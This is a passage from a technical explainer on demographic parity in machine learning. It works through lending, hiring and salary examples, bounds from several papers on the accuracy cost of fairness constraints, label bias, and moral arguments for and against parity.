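Parity can also reduce accuracy when the floor is zero, as an example from Rychener and colleagues shows. Suppose the bank knows one feature, which is high for 20% of each group. In group 1, 90% of applicants with a high value repay, compared with 40% of those with a low value. In group 0, the rates are 30% and 55%. Half of each group repays, so the base rates are equal. Yet the most accurate rule approves the 20% of group 1 with a high value and the 80% of group 0 with a low one. With groups of equal size, exact parity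 raises the lowest possible error from 38% to 41%, and the bank can reach 41% only by choosing at random which applicants with a low value in group 0 to approve.

The practical way to measure the accuracy lost to parity is to plot accuracy against the parity gap on the data at hand. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the best such curve that any model could achieve.

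Other fairness criteria need not have this cost. A perfect model satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates, because it makes no errors in either group. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes that the trade-off depends on the criterion, and that criteria based on error rates can often be met at little or no cost. Combining such a criterion with parity is another matter. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a decision with equalized odds has an overall error of at least

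$$\min(q,1-q)\left(1-\frac{|p_0-p_1|}{|q_0-q_1|}\right)$$

where $q$ is the base rate in the whole population. With two equally large groups and base rates of 60% and 40%, a parity gap of 0.05 allows an overall error as low as 7.5%. If the bank also wants equalized odds, the minimum is 37.5%. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the bank can shrink the parity gap only by making its decisions less dependent on who repays.

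### When the recorded label is biased

These error rates are all calculated as if the recorded label were correct. Rychener and colleagues argue that parity can improve accuracy when the label is a biased proxy for what the developer wants to predict, such as college grades for intellectual potential.

Their example has two features: the group, and a second feature that we can call strong or weak. The four combinations are equally common.

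| Applicants | True chance of success | Recorded chance of success | Most accurate model on recorded labels | Model with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, strong | 0.7 | 0.7 | Approve | Approve |
| Group 1, weak | 0.3 | 0.3 | Reject | Reject |
| Group 0, strong | 0.7 | 0.4 | Reject | Approve |
| Group 0, weak | 0.3 | 0.4 | Reject | Reject |

On the recorded labels, the ordinary model is wrong for 30% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, an average of 35%. Approving the strong applicants in group 0 raises the recorded error for those applicants from 40% to 60% and the average to 40%. On the true labels, it lowers the error for those applicants from 70% to 30% and the average from 40% to 30%. This doesn't conflict with Zhao and Gordon's bound, because the true base rates are equal, so the floor on true-label error is zero.

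The gain in this example depends on applying the same rule to both groups. In group 0, the recorded labels contain no information about who is strong, so approving the weak half instead of the strong half also satisfies parity, with the same recorded error of 0.40. The true error is then 0.50, which is worse than with no parity constraint. Here the bank could apply the same rule to both groups without a fairness penalty by leaving group out of the inputs, but real records usually contain proxies for group that make this harder.

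The argument also requires that the probability of true success, given everything in an applicant's record, have the same distribution in both groups. If it does, the best model for the true label satisfies parity without a penalty, and the penalty imposes a property that the developer already knows this model has. Equal base rates are not enough, as the example with 20% and 80% approval showed.

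The developer cannot confirm this condition from the recorded data, which contain no true labels. The table of recorded outcomes would be the same if the labels were accurate and strong applicants in group 0 really succeeded only 40% of the time. Parity would then raise the error from 0.35 to 0.40. More records with the same kind of label would not distinguish the two explanations. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a study of how people assigned the labels or a better measure of success for some of the applicants. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) makes the assumption explicit by having the developer model the process that biased the data.

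### Which constraint recovers the right model

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when a fairness constraint on biased data leads back to the best classifier for the true labels. They assume unlimited data, and they assume that this classifier approves the same share of both groups and has the same error rate $\eta$ in each. The disadvantaged group makes up a share $r$ of the population, and someone has wrongly changed a fraction $\nu$ of its positive labels to negative. Equal opportunity then recovers the right classifier whenever

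$$2r\nu(1-\eta)<1-2\eta$$

Blum and Stangl judge demographic parity inadequate for this task. But Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive a condition under which parity recovers the best classifier, and it reduces to the same inequality when biased labels are the only problem. Changing labels doesn't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still approves equal shares of both groups in the biased data. If the groups are equally large and the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, parity recovers it as long as $\nu$ is below 89%.

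Blum and Stangl's criticism of parity holds when qualified people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified and a perfect classifier exists, but half of the disadvantaged group's qualified members are missing from the records. The perfect classifier approves a third of that group's records and half of the other group's, so a parity constraint rules it out. Equal opportunity allows the classifier because it approves every qualified person in the records, whichever group they belong to.

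Mild label bias may leave little accuracy to recover. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping 20% of the disadvantaged racial group's positive labels on COMPAS barely changed a logistic regression's balanced accuracy, which went from 0.67 to 0.68. Flipping all of them lowered it to 0.55.

### Parity does not determine who benefits

Rychener and colleagues also give an example in which parity makes the model less accurate and arguably less fair. An employer sets salaries by predicting each candidate's skill. For candidates aged 40 or under, skill equals their normalised college grade. For older candidates, grades are irrelevant and skill depends on work experience, which the employer doesn't observe. Skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both age groups.

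Without a penalty, the best model predicts each younger candidate's skill exactly and predicts 0.5 for every older candidate. The predictions have different distributions, so the model violates parity even though the two groups are equally skilled. With exact parity, the best model is

$$\tfrac12+r_1\big(x-\tfrac12\big)$$

for everyone, where $x$ is the college grade and $r_1$ is the share of younger candidates. If the age groups are equally large, predictions range from 0.25 to 0.75 in both. An outstanding older candidate with the lowest grade gets 0.25, while an incompetent one with the highest grade gets 0.75. A lottery would serve older candidates just as well. Younger candidates lose too, since the most skilled of them now gets 0.75 instead of 1.

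Mean squared error rises from $r_0/12$ to $r_0(1+r_1)/12$, an increase of 50% with equal groups. (The paper prints a much larger value for the parity model. It can't be the minimum, because predicting 0.5 for everybody also satisfies parity and has an error of only 1/12.)

The cause is missing information about one group, which a penalty can't supply. If the employer recorded work experience, the model could predict everyone's skill exactly, and parity would follow without any loss of accuracy. A large accuracy loss under a parity penalty is therefore a reason to check whether the features are less informative for one group than for the other.

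As with the coin-flip representation earlier, matching two distributions fixes how many people in each group get a good outcome, but not which people. A bank could choose applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) objects that parity permits such arbitrary rules, and suggests treating it as an ideal that a fairer world would meet naturally. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an organisation that deliberately selects unqualified members of a group and later cites their failures to justify discrimination. It also describes an innocent mistake, in which an organisation looking for talent selects people interested in economics from every group, unaware that the most talented members of one group tend to choose other subjects.

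Adding a penalty to a prediction loss offers some protection, because choosing the right people still lowers the loss. For regression with exact parity, the best predictor in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) uses ranks within each group, like the adjustment by Wang and colleagues, so it preserves the order within each group. This protects a group only to the extent that its original ranking was accurate, and the older candidates had no meaningful ranking to preserve.

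### How the penalty changes the best decision

Finocchiaro (2023), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, studies when a penalty changes the decision that a fully flexible model should make. Take two applicants from different groups, with repayment probabilities $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is larger. Without a penalty, the bank approves anyone above 0.5. If it adds $\lambda$ times the parity gap to the average error, it treats the two differently only if

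$$a>\tfrac12+\lambda\quad\text{and}\quad b<\tfrac12-\lambda$$

Otherwise the bank approves both applicants if $a+b$ is above 1 and rejects both if it is below. With $\lambda=0.2$, applicants at 0.65 and 0.45 both get loans, so the penalty helps the weaker one. Applicants at 0.60 and 0.35 are both rejected, so the stronger one loses a loan without any benefit to the weaker one. From $\lambda=0.5$ upwards, the bank never needs to treat the two differently.

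Under mild conditions, Finocchiaro proves that a penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged in every population only if those decisions also minimise the penalty, or if the penalty is constant. Bounded group loss, which penalises each group's prediction error, passes this test. It can still help a model that isn't flexible enough to fit both groups well. The parity penalty fails the test because approving everyone or no one always minimises it, regardless of who would repay.

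A parity penalty can still have no effect on some datasets. In German lending data, 72.8% of applicants aged 25 or over had a good outcome, compared with 57.8% of younger ones. Both rates are above one half, so the bank would approve the average member of either group. Finocchiaro trained linear models with several fairness penalties on this data and found no significant change in fairness at any penalty weight. A flat curve from a sweep of $\lambda$ therefore doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug.

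### The case for parity as a goal

Defenders of parity often argue that it shouldn't be judged by how well predictions match the recorded labels. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) counts it as an advantage that parity doesn't use labels, which are often noisy or reflect personal prejudice. In hiring, for instance, even defining a good employee is hard. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls parity a "non-conservative criterion" because it often forces a change in the status quo, which is what supporters of affirmative action want. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) links parity to affirmative action policies in India and the United States, and lists the two standard objections to parity, that it is not meritocratic and that it reduces efficiency.

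*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) examines the moral argument in more detail. It starts from a rule drawn from work by Friedler and colleagues, which recommends parity when the groups have equal abilities but the measurements make them look different. This is close to Rychener and colleagues' case of the biased label. Reuben Binns extends the argument to differences that are real but unjust. Suppose women have worse repayment records than men. The records may be misleading because lenders gave men more time to repay. Or they may be accurate because women are more likely to be single parents, which makes repayment harder. In the second case parity reduces accuracy, but a defender of parity can argue that women shouldn't be disadvantaged by circumstances they did not choose.

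Hertweck and colleagues find this reply attractive but not valid in general. In their counterexample, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, and their children are more often born with a painful, life-shortening disease. A prenatal treatment prevents the disease but causes migraines, and a test predicts perfectly who needs it. Parity would mean withholding treatment from a child who needs it or giving it to one who doesn't. Equal treatment rates would benefit nobody, even though the difference in need results from injustice. They note that many other supposedly good outcomes also harm some of the people who receive them, such as admission to a university course that is too demanding.

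Hertweck and colleagues also describe a case for parity that requires no past injustice. After a flood, rescue drones save the most lives if they go to the crowded city first, but this makes members of one group ten times as likely to survive as members of another, who live mostly in the suburbs. Everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the difference is hard to justify, even if people chose freely where to live. They don't recommend exact parity here, because too many people would die. They favour a compromise between the number saved and the balance between the groups, which in a penalised model corresponds to an intermediate value of $\lambda$.

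Conditional demographic parity, another compromise, requires equal approval rates only among people who share chosen characteristics, such as income band. Its penalty is the equalized-odds penalty with income bands in place of labels. The dispute is then over which characteristics to choose. If past discrimination lowered one group's incomes, comparing people within income bands leaves that disadvantage in place.
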